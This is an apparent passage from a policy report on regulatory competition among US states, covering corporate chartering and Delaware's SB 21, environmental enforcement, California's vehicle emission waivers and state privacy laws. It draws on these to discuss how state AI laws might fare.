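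Romano (2014) argues in *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* that this dependence helps Delaware attract companies. A state that would have to raise other taxes if companies left has a strong reason to keep its corporate law up to date.

### Cary, Winter and Romano

In 1974 William Cary, a Columbia law professor who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, described competition among states for corporate charters as a "race for the bottom". He argued that because managers decide where a company incorporates, a state that wants revenue from incorporations will write laws that suit managers at shareholders' expense. He thought Delaware's court decisions favored managers in this way.

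Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that Cary had left out the capital markets. Suppose a state's law lets managers take 5 percent of a company's value for themselves. Investors will pay about 5 percent less for its shares, so the company raises money on worse terms than its competitors, and a bidder can buy it cheaply and replace the managers. Managers who want to keep their jobs will therefore pick a state whose law is good for shareholders, and states will compete to offer such laws.

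Both men assumed that companies can move easily and that states want to attract them. In 1985, Roberta Romano, a Yale law professor, used data to examine the dispute. She found that states that get a larger share of their revenue from franchise taxes update their corporate law faster, and that companies tend to move from slower states to faster ones. She also found that share prices didn't fall when companies announced a move, which supported Winter's view.

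### Share prices and firm value

Hers was one of eight event studies of companies changing their state of incorporation. An event study compares a share's actual price change around an announcement with the change a statistical model predicts. All eight found gains, though some were only marginally significant. The average gain was 1.28 percent, or $128 million for a $10 billion company.

Companies often reincorporate in another state because they are planning something else, such as a merger, so investors may be responding to the plan rather than the move. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2002) raise this objection in *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law?* and add that managers may schedule the vote on the move when business is going well. Romano had sorted the moves in her study by the accompanying plan and found no significant difference in returns, which is better evidence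 against the first objection than the second.

*Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (Daines 2001) compared companies incorporated in Delaware with others from 1981 to 1996. It used Tobin's Q, a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets, and controlled for size, industry, profitability and other differences. Delaware companies were worth about 5 percent more and were more likely to receive takeover bids.

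However, the premium varied a lot, from 12 percent in 1986 to 5 percent in 1987, and from 4 percent in 1991 to 12 percent in 1992. Bebchuk and his coauthors found this hard to attribute to Delaware law, which changed far less from year to year. They also asked why so many companies would have passed up a 5 percent gain that cost them almost nothing. The companies that chose Delaware probably differed in other ways that could explain why they were worth more.

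Subramanian (2004), in *The Disappearing Delaware Effect*, refined Daines's method and extended the data to 2002. Small Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere from 1991 to 1996, but not afterwards. Larger companies, which made up 98 percent of the sample by size, showed no premium in any year. In an earlier draft, Subramanian suggested that Delaware may have lost its distinctiveness in the mid-1990s, when its law on resisting takeovers came to resemble other states'. A later study, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Delaware Incorporation Affect Firm Value?* (2015), found that companies chartered outside their home state, including those chartered in Delaware, had a higher cost of equity.

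These results count against the claim that Delaware law makes companies much more valuable. They also cast some doubt on Cary's argument, since investors don't seem to value companies less for choosing the state he criticized. But comparing states with one another can't show whether competition has made the law worse in all of them. Delaware could be slightly better than the rest because of its expert judges, while every state, including Delaware, favors managers too much.

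### Where companies choose to incorporate

Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen looked instead at what attracts companies to a state, and found that companies mostly choose between Delaware and the state where they have their headquarters. States with more antitakeover statutes, which make it harder to buy a company against its managers' wishes, kept more of their local companies and attracted more from elsewhere. California had no such statutes and kept relatively few. Share prices fell in Massachusetts, Ohio and Pennsylvania after those states adopted extreme antitakeover statutes, but the states did not lose charters.

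Antitakeover statutes are some of the best evidence for Cary, because managers gain from them and shareholders generally lose. Romano answers that the politics of these laws are unusual, since often a single local company facing a hostile bid asks legislators to help save its headquarters and jobs. Delaware, where few of the companies it charters have employees, adopted such laws later than most states and wrote milder ones. When Pennsylvania passed its harshest statute, most of the state's public companies opted out under pressure from large investors. On this account, the statutes reflect lobbying by local employers more than competition for charters.

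Eldar and Magnolfi (2020), in *Regulatory Competition and the Market for Corporate Law*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Bebchuk and Cohen. They used companies' choices of where to incorporate from 1995 to 2013 to estimate how much different kinds of company like or dislike particular laws. Their model allows for inertia because many companies never reconsider where they incorporated. An estimate based only on where companies are incorporated at a single date would count a company that chose Ohio decades ago as a success for Ohio's takeover law.

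Eldar and Magnolfi found that most companies dislike antitakeover statutes and rules that shield officers from liability. Using their model, they estimated that Delaware would lose a significant share of its companies and revenue if it adopted such laws. Nevada, which protects managers heavily, had grown mainly by attracting small companies.

Delaware's share of public companies rose from about 35 percent in 1980 to almost 60 percent in 2010. In their later paper, *Explaining Delaware's Dominance*, Eldar and Magnolfi (2026) attribute virtually all of this rise to mergers and to the growth of institutional investors such as pension funds. These investors value judges who can adapt the law to a new kind of deal and rule against managers when necessary. Delaware's courts were not a safe choice for managers during this period. They upheld the "poison pill", a powerful defense against hostile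 bids, in 1985, ruled against its use in two cases in 1988, and became more permissive again in 1995.

Nevada's success doesn't clearly support either side. Michal Barzuza and David Smith found that companies incorporated there correct their published accounts more often than others, which suggests that lax law attracts badly run companies. But *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value* (Eldar 2017) found no convincing evidence that incorporating in Nevada lowers share prices. A small company may reasonably prefer weaker shareholder rights if one lawsuit could ruin it.

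### How many states compete

Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar questioned whether there was a race at all. In *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law* (2002), they calculated what each state would earn each year from chartering a typical public company that did no business there:

| State | Annual revenue from one more company |
|---|---|
| Delaware | $150,000 |
| Georgia | $5,000 |
| Virginia | $850 |
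| Nevada | $85 |
| California | $20 |
| Texas | $0 |

Most states would have earned less than $100. Nevada's annual report fee brought in at most $17,000 a year from the roughly 200 public companies with headquarters elsewhere. States that charge so little can't be competing for the money, and Kahan and Kamar found that lawyers' fees gave them little reason to compete either.

Romano thinks their test for competition is too strict, since a state may be competing even if it only wants to keep the companies it has. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving a merger without properly informing themselves, at a time when liability insurance for directors was already becoming scarce. Within two years 35 states had reduced directors' liability, most of them by copying Delaware's solution. Legislative records in several states show that lawmakers wanted to stop local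 companies from leaving for Delaware. This is evidence of competition, though of a fairly mild kind.

Mark Roe, a Harvard law professor, argues in *Delaware's Competition* (2003) that both sides are looking at the wrong competitor, because Delaware has more to fear from the federal government than from other states. When an issue is big enough, Congress or a federal agency takes it over or threatens to. Congress did so with takeover bids in the 1960s and with the independence of company directors after the Enron accounting scandal. If Roe is right, we can't use the record of chartering to learn what states would do if the federal government left them alone, because Delaware's lawmakers never had that freedom.

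### Departures since the Tesla ruling

Competition became much more visible in early 2024, when Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla. Tesla reincorporated in Texas that June. The Delaware Supreme Court later reversed the ruling, but by then other companies had followed.

Jetley and Mulford's *DExit Trends* counts 33 public companies worth at least $250 million that left Delaware between January 2024 and 1 July 2026, and five that moved in. If Delaware's share of companies this size is about the same as its share of all public companies, roughly 1.5 percent of its companies this size left during that period.

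Companies are proposing to leave Delaware at a faster pace, and Texas is gaining on Nevada as a destination. Glass Lewis' *The State of US Reincorporation in 2025* (2025) found that 13 of the 18 companies that proposed leaving Delaware in the 2025 season wanted to go to Nevada and two to Texas. Law360's *More Companies Look To Leave Delaware For Texas In 2026* (2026) reported that 17 companies had sought to move from Delaware to Texas by June of the 2026 season, and that investors had approved 11 of the moves.

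Many of these companies have a founder or other investor who can largely decide the vote. Michael Dell held 78 percent of the votes at Dell Technologies, whose shareholders approved a move to Texas in June 2026. Of the 12 companies that left Delaware in the first half of 2026, six had a single holder with more than a third of the votes. But some widely held companies have started leaving too. At the trucking company ArcBest, where the largest holder was the asset manager BlackRock with 15 percent, the move passed with 63 percent. Shareholders can also refuse, as they did at Archer Aviation, where a proposal to move to Texas got only 31 percent.

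New companies still mostly choose Delaware. Its share of larger companies going public fell to 77 percent in 2025 but rose to 87 percent in the first half of 2026. Measured by company value, its share in that half-year was 7 percent, because SpaceX, valued at $1.77 trillion, chose Texas.

None of this has hurt Delaware's budget so far. Even if each of the 33 companies had paid twice the $150,000 in Kahan and Kamar's example, the state would have lost about $10 million a year, less than 1 percent of its franchise tax revenue. In June 2026 DEFAC forecast that the tax would bring in $1.34 billion in each of the next two fiscal years, slightly more than in 2026.

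### The states change their laws

Delaware changed its corporate law in response, well before it had lost much revenue. In March 2025 it enacted Senate Bill 21, which makes it harder for shareholders to challenge deals between a company and its controlling shareholder. Delaware judges had been reviewing more of these deals for "entire fairness", a demanding test of the price and the process. Under the new law, approval by informed, disinterested directors or by disinterested shareholders can protect a deal from that review, though some deals need both approvals. The law also limits shareholders' access to company records.

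Delaware's motive is fairly clear. Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended the statute for the state, acknowledges that legislators acted amid concern about companies leaving, and that supporters stressed the need to protect franchise revenue.

A shareholder of Clearway Energy challenged the law in a suit over the company's $117 million purchase of assets from its controlling shareholder. He argued that the law took away the Court of Chancery's constitutional powers and eliminated shareholders' existing claims. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026. The law therefore covers past deals as well as new ones, except where a suit was pending by 17 February 2025.

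Texas opened a specialized business court in September 2024. In May and June 2025 it wrote into statute the presumption that directors' business decisions are sound, and it let companies require shareholders to own a minimum stake before they sue on the company's behalf. Nevada also expanded its protections for directors and officers. All three states changed their laws in ways that managers and controlling shareholders wanted.

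Texas may not stay on this course. A Bloomberg columnist, in Newsday's *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026), expects the election of a Democratic governor, Gina Hinojosa, to weaken the technology executives who pushed for insider-friendly rules. Texas also has less revenue to lose than Delaware if companies leave, unless it now charges them much more than it did in 2002.

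### Whether this is a race, and in which direction

Senate Bill 21 looks like the race Cary described. Powerful insiders threatened to leave Delaware, a few did, and the state gave them more protection from shareholders. Delaware may have overestimated the risk of companies leaving. Some observers had predicted an exodus when the state earlier banned bylaws that make shareholders pay a company's legal costs if they sue and lose. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What the Past Can Teach Us About SB 21* reports that companies did not leave in significant numbers. Engel argues that officials relax environmental rules for firms that would have stayed anyway, and the same may be true here.

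Defenders of competition can cite *Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), which found that SB21 had no discernible effect on the value of Delaware companies. Some of the lawsuits the law prevents may have cost shareholders more than they recovered. But an average can hide losses at companies with controlling shareholders, which the law affects most.

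The longer record doesn't fully fit either the race-to-the-bottom or the race-to-the-top theory. Delaware has more than ten times as many companies as Nevada, though a completed race to the bottom should have taken most companies to Nevada years ago. A race to the top should have made companies worth lastingly more in Delaware, but the evidence for this is weak. Who makes the choice seems to matter most. When large investors have a say, companies have mostly chosen a state whose judges will sometimes rule against managers. Companies whose founder controls the vote are more likely to leave for a state whose judges rarely will.

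The price pressure in Winter's argument protects investors much better before they buy shares than after. When a founder first sells shares, buyers can pay less if the company's state protects them poorly, so the founder bears the cost. After the sale, a founder with most of the votes can move the company to a laxer state, and the existing shareholders bear part of any fall in the share price.

### What carries over to other rules

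Chartering differs from most regulation in that companies can move to another state's law almost for free, and the people a bad law harms are investors, who can take it into account when they buy shares. Romano explicitly bases her favorable view of competition on the assumption that corporate law has no significant effect on anyone else.

Without that assumption, capital markets can reward lax rules. Suppose a lax safety rule saves an AI developer $20 million a year in testing but exposes strangers to $100 million a year in expected harm. Unless the victims can recover most of that in court, or customers stop buying, the developer's shares would be worth more under the lax rule, and investors would want it to move to the state with that rule. So even if Winter and Romano were clearly right about corporate law, that would be little reason to let states compete over AI safety.

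The pessimistic evidence is also hard to apply to state AI laws, because it depends on companies being able to leave. A developer can't escape a market-access rule by moving its charter to another state.

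## Evidence from environmental regulation

A company has to build somewhere else to escape a state's pollution rules, and weak rules harm people who live nearby instead of investors. The environmental record is therefore a better guide than corporate chartering to how states compete over most other kinds of regulation.

Researchers have studied whether firms move to escape strict rules and whether states change their rules in response to rival states. People often confuse these two questions, but the answers could differ because officials may misjudge how likely firms are to leave.

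### Whether firms move

*Environmental Federalism* (Millimet 2013), a survey of the field, reports that reviews in the 1990s put the effect of environmental rules on plant location close to zero. But many of the studies they covered compared different places at a single point in time. A state may have strict rules because it has a lot of industry and therefore a lot of pollution, so these comparisons can make strict rules appear not to deter plants even when they do.

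Later researchers used the federal Clean Air Act. Since 1972 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has classified every county by whether its air meets national standards for each of several pollutants. In a county that fails, a plant making a large investment must install state-of-the-art pollution-control equipment. Since 1977 such a plant has also had to offset any new emissions with cuts from another source in the same county. Counties that pass have milder rules for large investments and almost none for existing plants.

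Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, matched these classifications with 1.75 million observations of manufacturing plants from 1967 to 1987. The stricter rules apply only to plants that emit the pollutant in question, so he could compare polluting and clean plants in the same county. In Pittsburgh, for example, both kinds of plant cut back during the recession of the early 1980s. Pittsburgh's county failed the standards for all four pollutants he studied, so simply comparing counties would have made the whole decline look like an effect of the rules.

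He estimated that between 1972 and 1987 the failing counties lost about 590,000 jobs, $37 billion in capital and $75 billion in output in polluting industries, relative to counties that passed. The lost jobs equaled 3.4 percent of all manufacturing employment. These estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for jobs runs from about 118,000 to 1.07 million, and the intervals for capital and output include zero.

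The words "relative to" are important, because a job that moves from a strict county to a lenient one widens the gap between them twice. Here is an example with 100 jobs:

| What happens | Strict county | Lenient county | Gap between them | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plant closes | −100 | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| The plant moves | −100 | +100 | 200 | 0 |

If all the job losses in Greenstone's estimate were moves to lenient counties, the strict counties would have lost about 295,000 jobs and the country none. He doubts that all the jobs moved, because steel and paper mills are expensive to relocate and a lenient county can become a strict one. The rules also slowed growth at plants that stayed open, so his figures include more than relocations.

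Losing a job to another state is as bad for a governor as losing it altogether, but the country as a whole suffers only the disruption of the move. States can therefore have a reason to weaken their rules even when strict rules do little damage to the national economy.

Other studies of the same classifications have similar findings. Millimet reviews one by Randy Becker and Vernon Henderson, which found that failing the ozone standard reduced the expected number of new plants in four polluting industries by 26 to 45 percent. Millimet cautions that such effects typically appear only in the most polluting industries, because environmental costs are a small part of total costs for most others. This fits the prediction that rules on production drive firms away mainly when compliance is a large expense.

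The newer evidence also weakens Engel's claim, based on location studies available in 1997, that states gain almost nothing by relaxing their standards. States may gain something in industries such as chemicals.

### Whether states react to one another

Engel also surveyed state environmental regulators and concluded that many states relax their standards to attract or keep industry. A survey can reveal motives that pollution statistics can't, but it is less useful for measuring how much the rules weakened.

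Matthew Potoski also surveyed state air agencies, but he reported in 2001 that many states had exceeded the federal minimum for clean air, which wouldn't happen in a completed race to the bottom. The two surveys are compatible because a state can relax a standard and still exceed the federal one.

Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet studied whether states react to each other's environmental regulation, using manufacturers' spending on pollution control to measure how strict each state was. According to Konisky's (2007) summary in *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition*, states responded to changes in neighboring states within about two years and in more distant states within about five. They followed states that had initially been stricter but did not react to those that had been laxer, which looks more like a race to the top than a race to the bottom.

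It is harder to say why states follow each other. Millimet lists three possible reasons: states compete for firms and residents, pollution from one state changes what its neighbor needs to do, or voters judge their own officials against those next door. In all three cases one state's policy would depend on another's, so a correlation between neighbors' policies doesn't show which reason is right. The pattern Fredriksson and Millimet found fits voter comparisons at least as well as competition for firms and residents. Competition might also raise standards if states want firms that don't pollute. In a passage quoted by Good Authority, Konisky speculates that states may advertise a clean environment to service companies, much as they advertise their schools.

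In the 1980s President Reagan gave states more responsibility for environmental policy, which offered a test of what they would do with more freedom. List and Gerking (2000), in *Regulatory Federalism and Environmental Protection in the United States*, used state data going back to 1929 and found no decline in environmental quality after the change. Arik Levinson looked for stronger competition between states in the same period, using data on pollution-control spending and hazardous waste disposal taxes, and found no convincing evidence of it.

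This test was milder than it sounds, because Reagan did not repeal the national air standards. States got more control over how to meet them but couldn't drop them. Konisky notes that Reagan made the change mostly through administrative reforms and cuts in grants to states.

### Enforcement below the written standard

States do much of the enforcement of federal pollution law, so a state that can't lower a federal standard can still carry out fewer inspections. A decline in inspections is also less visible to voters than a change in the law. If competition among states weakens environmental protection at all, enforcement is a likely place to find the effect.

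Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, examined how states enforced federal air, water and hazardous waste laws each year from 1985 to 2000. He found clear evidence that a state's enforcement effort depended on that of the states it competes with for investment. States lowered their effort when competitors did, as the race-to-the-bottom theory predicts, but they also raised it when competitors did, which the theory does not predict.

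Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, found a more one-sided response in surface mining after measuring the gap between each state's enforcement and the average of its competitors. States adjusted their enforcement when it was stricter than their competitors' but not when it was laxer. Coal can't move, but a mining company can choose which state's coal to dig next, so states may face more pressure over mining than over an existing factory.

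Konisky and Woods later studied 35 years of enforcement of the surface mining and air pollution laws in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, and found the downward pattern in both. The air pollution finding conflicts with Konisky's earlier result, but the newer study should probably count for more because it covers a longer period. The effect in mining was stronger under Republican presidents, possibly because their administrations supervised the states less closely. If so, federal oversight had been limiting competition among the states.

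Politics within the states doesn't seem to explain these reactions. *The politics of environmental enforcement*, a study of hazardous waste law, finds that a state's response to its neighbors doesn't depend on its governor's party. This modestly supports competition as the explanation.

If states weaken enforcement because they fear losing firms, the most vulnerable states should do it most. Konisky tested this with four measures of vulnerability: a small economy, slow growth, industries that can move easily, and industries that pollute heavily. He found modest evidence that states with small economies respond more to their competitors, and little support for the other three measures. In several cases, contrary to the theory, only the least vulnerable states responded at all. Officials may be poor judges of which firms would leave, as Engel argued, or they may be reacting to their neighbors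 for some other reason.

States also have a motive to enforce less when the damage falls on someone else. Under the Clean Water Act, a state can issue and enforce permits in place of the EPA. Millimet describes a study by Hilary Sigman that used data from 501 river monitoring stations to compare water quality under the same federal law before and after states took over. Quality fell by 4 percent downstream of those states and by 6 percent in rivers that form their borders.

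### The effect of federal floors on the evidence

Nearly all of these studies use data from after 1970, when Congress had already set national minimum standards for air, and major laws on water, waste and mining followed within the decade. The evidence therefore mostly shows how states compete above federal minimums, or in enforcing them. It can't show how far states would have weakened their rules without those minimums. If a study finds that states kept their written standards, the reason could be that competition is harmless or that the federal minimums prevented the harm.

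Some states have "No More Stringent" laws, which prevent their environmental agencies from going beyond federal requirements. By the mid-1990s, at least 24 states had such a law for at least one program. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, studied when states adopted these laws and how broad they were, and found that economic competition between states drove their spread. This is the best evidence that competition affects written law as well as enforcement. If Congress repealed a federal air standard, a state with a broad law of this kind would have no standard of its own.

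A floor may also shift competition to other policies, as Revesz argued. *Chasing the Smokestack*, by Fredriksson, List and Millimet, examined competition among states over three kinds of policy together and found that a state may respond to a rival's change in one policy by changing another. A study of environmental rules alone could therefore miss part of the competition. But the paper's data run from 1977 to 1994, after the main floors were in place, so they don't show that the floors caused states to compete in other ways.

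The case for a floor is much clearer where pollution crosses borders. According to Millimet, Spencer Banzhaf and Andrew Chupp simulated air pollution from American power plants under three arrangements. In the ideal one, each state takes full account of the harm it does to others. A single national policy left people only 0.2 percent worse off than that, even though it ignored differences among the states. People were 31.5 percent worse off than in the ideal case when each state considered only its own residents.

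A little evidence predates the floors. Greenstone writes that before 1970 few states thought it was in their interest to impose strict rules on polluters within their borders. Yet Millimet cites a history reporting that by 1965 several states had adopted strict limits on car emissions or were about to. The distinction between production rules and market-access rules would predict this difference, because the factories were local employers, while most states bought their cars from companies based elsewhere.

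### California's car standards

Car emissions are the main case in which a strict state rule has spread. A limit on tailpipe emissions is a market-access rule, since it covers every new car sold in the state. The state gets cleaner air, and much of the cost falls on companies, workers and customers elsewhere. Carmakers supported the first federal emissions law, in 1965, because they preferred a national rule to a growing number of state ones.

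In 1967 Congress prohibited states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles but made an exception for California, which had severe smog and was already regulating cars. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA must waive the prohibition for California unless it finds that the state was arbitrary in judging its standards to be at least as protective overall as the federal ones, that the state does not need them to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that they conflict with other requirements of the act, such as giving companies enough time to comply. In 1977 Congress let other states adopt standards identical to California's, as long as they give carmakers two years' notice.

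This arrangement is a federal ceiling with one exception. It limits the patchwork of state rules because carmakers never have to meet more than two sets of standards. For gasoline, however, the same act lets states require their own cleaner fuels, and Millimet reports that refiners ended up making more than 45 different blends. In a study he cites, adopting a clean fuel raised a state's wholesale gasoline prices by about 16 percent, and changing from its neighbors' fuel to a unique one raised them by at least 14 percent. This supports the argument for uniform product rules, though it also suggests that allowing one alternative standard costs much less than allowing fifty.

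Other states made California's standards harder for carmakers to ignore by adopting them. By early 2025, eleven other states had adopted California's newest car rule, which required 35 percent of new cars sold in 2026 to be electric, hydrogen-powered or plug-in hybrid, rising to 100 percent by 2035. Together with California, these states made up roughly a third of the American car market.

California's influence does not extend to environmental policy in general. *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet 2002) examined total spending on pollution control from 1977 to 1994 and found that California played at best a minor role in other states' decisions. Even its immediate neighbors did not appear to follow it. California's large economy was evidently not enough to make other states follow its policies. With cars, other states could copy a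 rule for a product their residents were already buying, and a federal statute set out how to do so.

### Congress cancels the waivers

Because California's standards need federal approval, they have always been vulnerable to changes in the federal government. The EPA refused California a waiver for greenhouse gas standards in 2008 and granted it in 2009 under a new president. The first Trump administration withdrew a later waiver in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022.

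In 2025 Congress canceled three of California's waivers under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel a recent agency rule and, like reconciliation, needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, had concluded that California's waivers were not rules and so fell outside the act, and the Senate parliamentarian agreed. Senate Republicans proceeded anyway, and on 22 May the Senate voted 51 to 44 to cancel the waiver for the new car rule. The other two waivers were for trucks. President Trump signed all three resolutions on 12 June.

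This is harder to undo than the 2019 withdrawal. Once Congress cancels a rule in this way, the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" unless a later law authorizes it. A future president who favors California's standards might therefore be unable to restore them without Congress.

California and ten other states sued the same day. They argue that a waiver is a decision about one state's request, so Congress could not cancel it through a procedure meant for rules. They face an obstacle much like the one in the BEAD statute: the Congressional Review Act bars courts from reviewing any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under it. The states have to persuade a judge that this bar doesn't apply when Congress uses the act in a way the act doesn't allow.

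Opponents are also challenging older waivers. Eight days after the president signed the resolutions, the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* that fuel producers could challenge the waiver restored in 2022. The Court decided only that they had the right to sue, but they could then pursue their claim that the Clean Air Act doesn't allow California to regulate cars to address climate change.

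California had also tried to make itself less dependent on waivers. In 2023 the largest truck makers promised to follow California's truck standards whatever happened to the state's authority, in return for more flexible rules. After Congress canceled the waivers, four of them sued to get out of the agreement, and the Justice Department joined them. In October 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked California from enforcing the agreement.

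In June 2025, California lost the legal power to require carmakers to meet its new standard in order to sell cars there, even though it had just as many car buyers as before. The states that had copied the standard lost that power too. California's market size allowed it to draw other states toward stricter standards only as long as the federal government gave permission.

State AI laws do not need such permission today, because Congress has not prohibited them. A federal AI statute could change that, and the car standards suggest that an exception for stricter states would be less secure than a floor. Congress would have to pass a new law to stop a state from going beyond a floor, whereas a federal agency could refuse to waive a ceiling, and every state that had copied the leader would then lose its rule too.

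## Evidence from privacy law

Congress has never passed a general consumer privacy law, so states that regulate personal data don't need a federal waiver like the one California lost for its car emissions rules. Solove (2026), in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*, notes that all the broad state laws apply to out-of-state businesses that operate in the state or collect data about its residents. These laws are market-access rules for digital products, so privacy law is the closest precedent for state AI law.

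### Breach notices

California was the first state to require companies to tell people when a security breach exposes their personal data, under a law that took effect in 2003. Few companies had done so voluntarily, because they feared the publicity. In 2004, con artists got personal data on nearly 145,000 people from ChoicePoint, a data broker in Atlanta, and the company at first told only the people who lived in California, about 35,000 of them. After intense criticism, it notified everyone affected.

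Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran (2021), in *Catalyzing Privacy Law*, describe how notices in California alerted people elsewhere to breaches that their own states let companies keep secret. At least 36 states had a notification law by 2007, and all 50 did by 2018. Some went further than California, such as by requiring companies to report breaches to a state agency. Many others were more lenient and excused companies from giving notice if they reasonably concluded that harm was unlikely. Still, every state ended up with more protection than before, without a federal statute requiring it.

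Breach notification laws seem to have benefited consumers modestly. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used Federal Trade Commission data from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that adopting a law reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 percent on average. Breaches caused at most about 35 percent of known identity thefts, so the reduction in all identity theft would be at most about 2 percent. An earlier draft, quoted in iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?*, found no statistically significant effect. Comparing states may understate the benefit, because when a company notifies customers nationwide, as ChoicePoint eventually did, people in states without a law get the warning too.

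### The California and Virginia models

The first comprehensive privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, began as a ballot measure. Alastair Mactaggart, a real estate developer, collected about 629,000 signatures for it. If voters had approved the measure, legislators would have needed a 70 percent vote in each house to amend it, so they passed their own bill in exchange for Mactaggart withdrawing the measure. In 2020, he led a successful campaign for a second ballot measure that revised the act.

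Most later states followed a weaker law that Virginia passed in 2021. Maryland's law of 2024 is one of the strictest since then.

| | California | Virginia | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to sue | Only over certain data breaches | None | None |
| Who enforces | A privacy agency and the attorney general | The attorney general, who must first give companies 30 days to fix a violation | The attorney general |
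| Opt-out signals | Companies must honor them | No requirement | Companies must honor them |
| Limits on collection | Data must be reasonably necessary for a purpose consumers would expect or that is compatible with it | Data must be reasonably necessary for the purposes the company discloses | Data must be reasonably necessary for the product or service the consumer requested |

An opt-out signal is a browser setting that tells every website a person visits not to sell their data. Without it, people have to ask each company separately.

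The limits on collection differ more in practice than in wording. Suppose the developer of a flashlight app wants to record users' locations and sell them to advertisers. In Virginia, the developer can disclose advertising as a purpose, though it needs consent for precise location data. In Maryland, the developer would have to show that the flashlight app needs location data to work. Maryland also bans the sale of sensitive data. FPF's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* calls limits like Virginia's "procedural" and describes Maryland's and California's as substantive.

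The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and U.S. PIRG Education Fund, two advocacy groups, have graded state privacy laws twice. According to EPIC's *States get failing grades for privacy laws, but tide may be turning* (2025), eight of the 19 laws at the time got an F and none got an A. A year earlier, California had received the only B. The grades reflect what the two groups want from a privacy law, including strong enforcement and individual rights, so a legislator who thinks lawsuits do more harm than good would grade the laws differently. But Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm that advises companies, also treats California as the exception. Its *Oklahoma enacts comprehensive privacy law* (2026) says that Oklahoma's act adds little to the consensus among the 18 laws in effect outside California.

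Twenty-three states now have comprehensive privacy laws, according to CCIA (2026), a technology trade group. Other counts reach 24, possibly because some trackers leave out Florida's narrower law. No state passed a new comprehensive law in 2025, but four did in 2026. Alabama and Oklahoma chose Virginia-style laws, and Louisiana's also follows much of the common model. Vermont's is among the broadest in the country.

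States have also been tightening their existing laws. In 2026 Connecticut, Delaware, Maryland and New Hampshire added requirements on subjects such as data brokers and sensitive information. Even Virginia moved to prohibit the sale of precise location data, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Privacy in Bloom* (2026). These laws have mostly moved away from Virginia's original version, whereas a race to the bottom would have moved them toward it.

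### Why Virginia's version spread

Competition for firms doesn't explain the weak laws well, because companies can't escape market-access rules by moving. Virginia may have wanted to please Amazon, which in 2018 had chosen the state for its second headquarters, but that hardly explains why Oklahoma and Alabama adopted similar laws.

Delaware loosened its corporate law in 2025 after a few companies left. But Wiley's *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again* (2026) reports that from January 2027 the state's privacy law will cover companies that handle the data of 10,000 residents, down from 35,000, and will set stricter limits on the use of sensitive data. A company can avoid Delaware's corporate law by reincorporating in another state, but doing so does not exempt it from the privacy law.

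The best evidence for competition comes from Vermont. In 2024 its legislature passed a bill with Maryland-style limits on data collection and a limited right to sue, and Governor Phil Scott vetoed it. Scott (2024) wrote in his veto letter that the right to sue would make Vermont "more hostile than any other state" to many businesses, and warned of "competitive disadvantages" for small and mid-sized ones. He asked for Connecticut's law instead. The state's attorney general, Clark (2024), called the claim about hostility "simply false". She wrote that Vermonters had been able to sue under the state's consumer protection act since 1967, and that the bill allowed suits only for actual damages and only over sensitive data.

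The bill would have covered out-of-state companies too, so it would have put Vermont's small businesses at a disadvantage mainly against larger companies, which can spread compliance costs over more customers. Still, Scott worried about his state's reputation with business, as the race-to-the-bottom theory predicts. The law he signed in 2026 does not include a right to sue, but the legislature declared that it would consider adding one if the attorney general doesn't get enough money to enforce the law.

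Lobbying with a ready-made bill explains more of the pattern. The text that most states use comes from a Washington State bill that borrowed terms from the European Union's 2018 data protection law. Microsoft, one of Washington's largest companies, promoted the bill. It had already extended the European law's main rights to its customers worldwide, so the bill would have cost it little but might have raised costs for competitors that didn't follow the European rules. The bill passed the state senate 46 to 1 but failed in 2019, after the American Civil Liberties Union and consumer groups opposed it as too weak, and failed again in 2020.

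Virginia then passed a similar bill, and Reuters reported in November 2021 that Amazon had drafted it. According to CPO Magazine's *EPIC*, EPIC and U.S. PIRG make the broader claim that California's is the only state model that a big technology company did not originally draft. Both groups are opponents of the industry, but the history of the Washington and Virginia bills supports their claim.

A model bill is attractive to a legislator with a small staff because another state has already tried it and the biggest companies won't fight it. This would explain why states with little in common have passed nearly the same text, and some AI bills have been drafted in a similar way. Party control explains less, because Democratic-controlled Colorado and Connecticut also started from the Washington text, although they added to it. Without the model bill, some states might have copied California,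 and others might have passed nothing.

A federal privacy law might be just as weak, since the same companies can lobby Congress. CCIA already argues for a single national framework, saying that differences among state laws raise costs, although many of those laws are based on a text the industry helped write.

### California as a catalyst

Chander and colleagues, writing before most of these laws existed, argued that California was driving American privacy law more than Europe was. They gave four reasons why other states would copy its act:

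- California had a reputation for expertise, because it had passed earlier privacy laws and was home to Silicon Valley.
- Companies would be less likely to oppose a bill that resembled a law they already had to follow.
- The act was short enough to copy, unlike the European law.
- The European law had already made large companies invest in compliance, which would lower their resistance to state laws.

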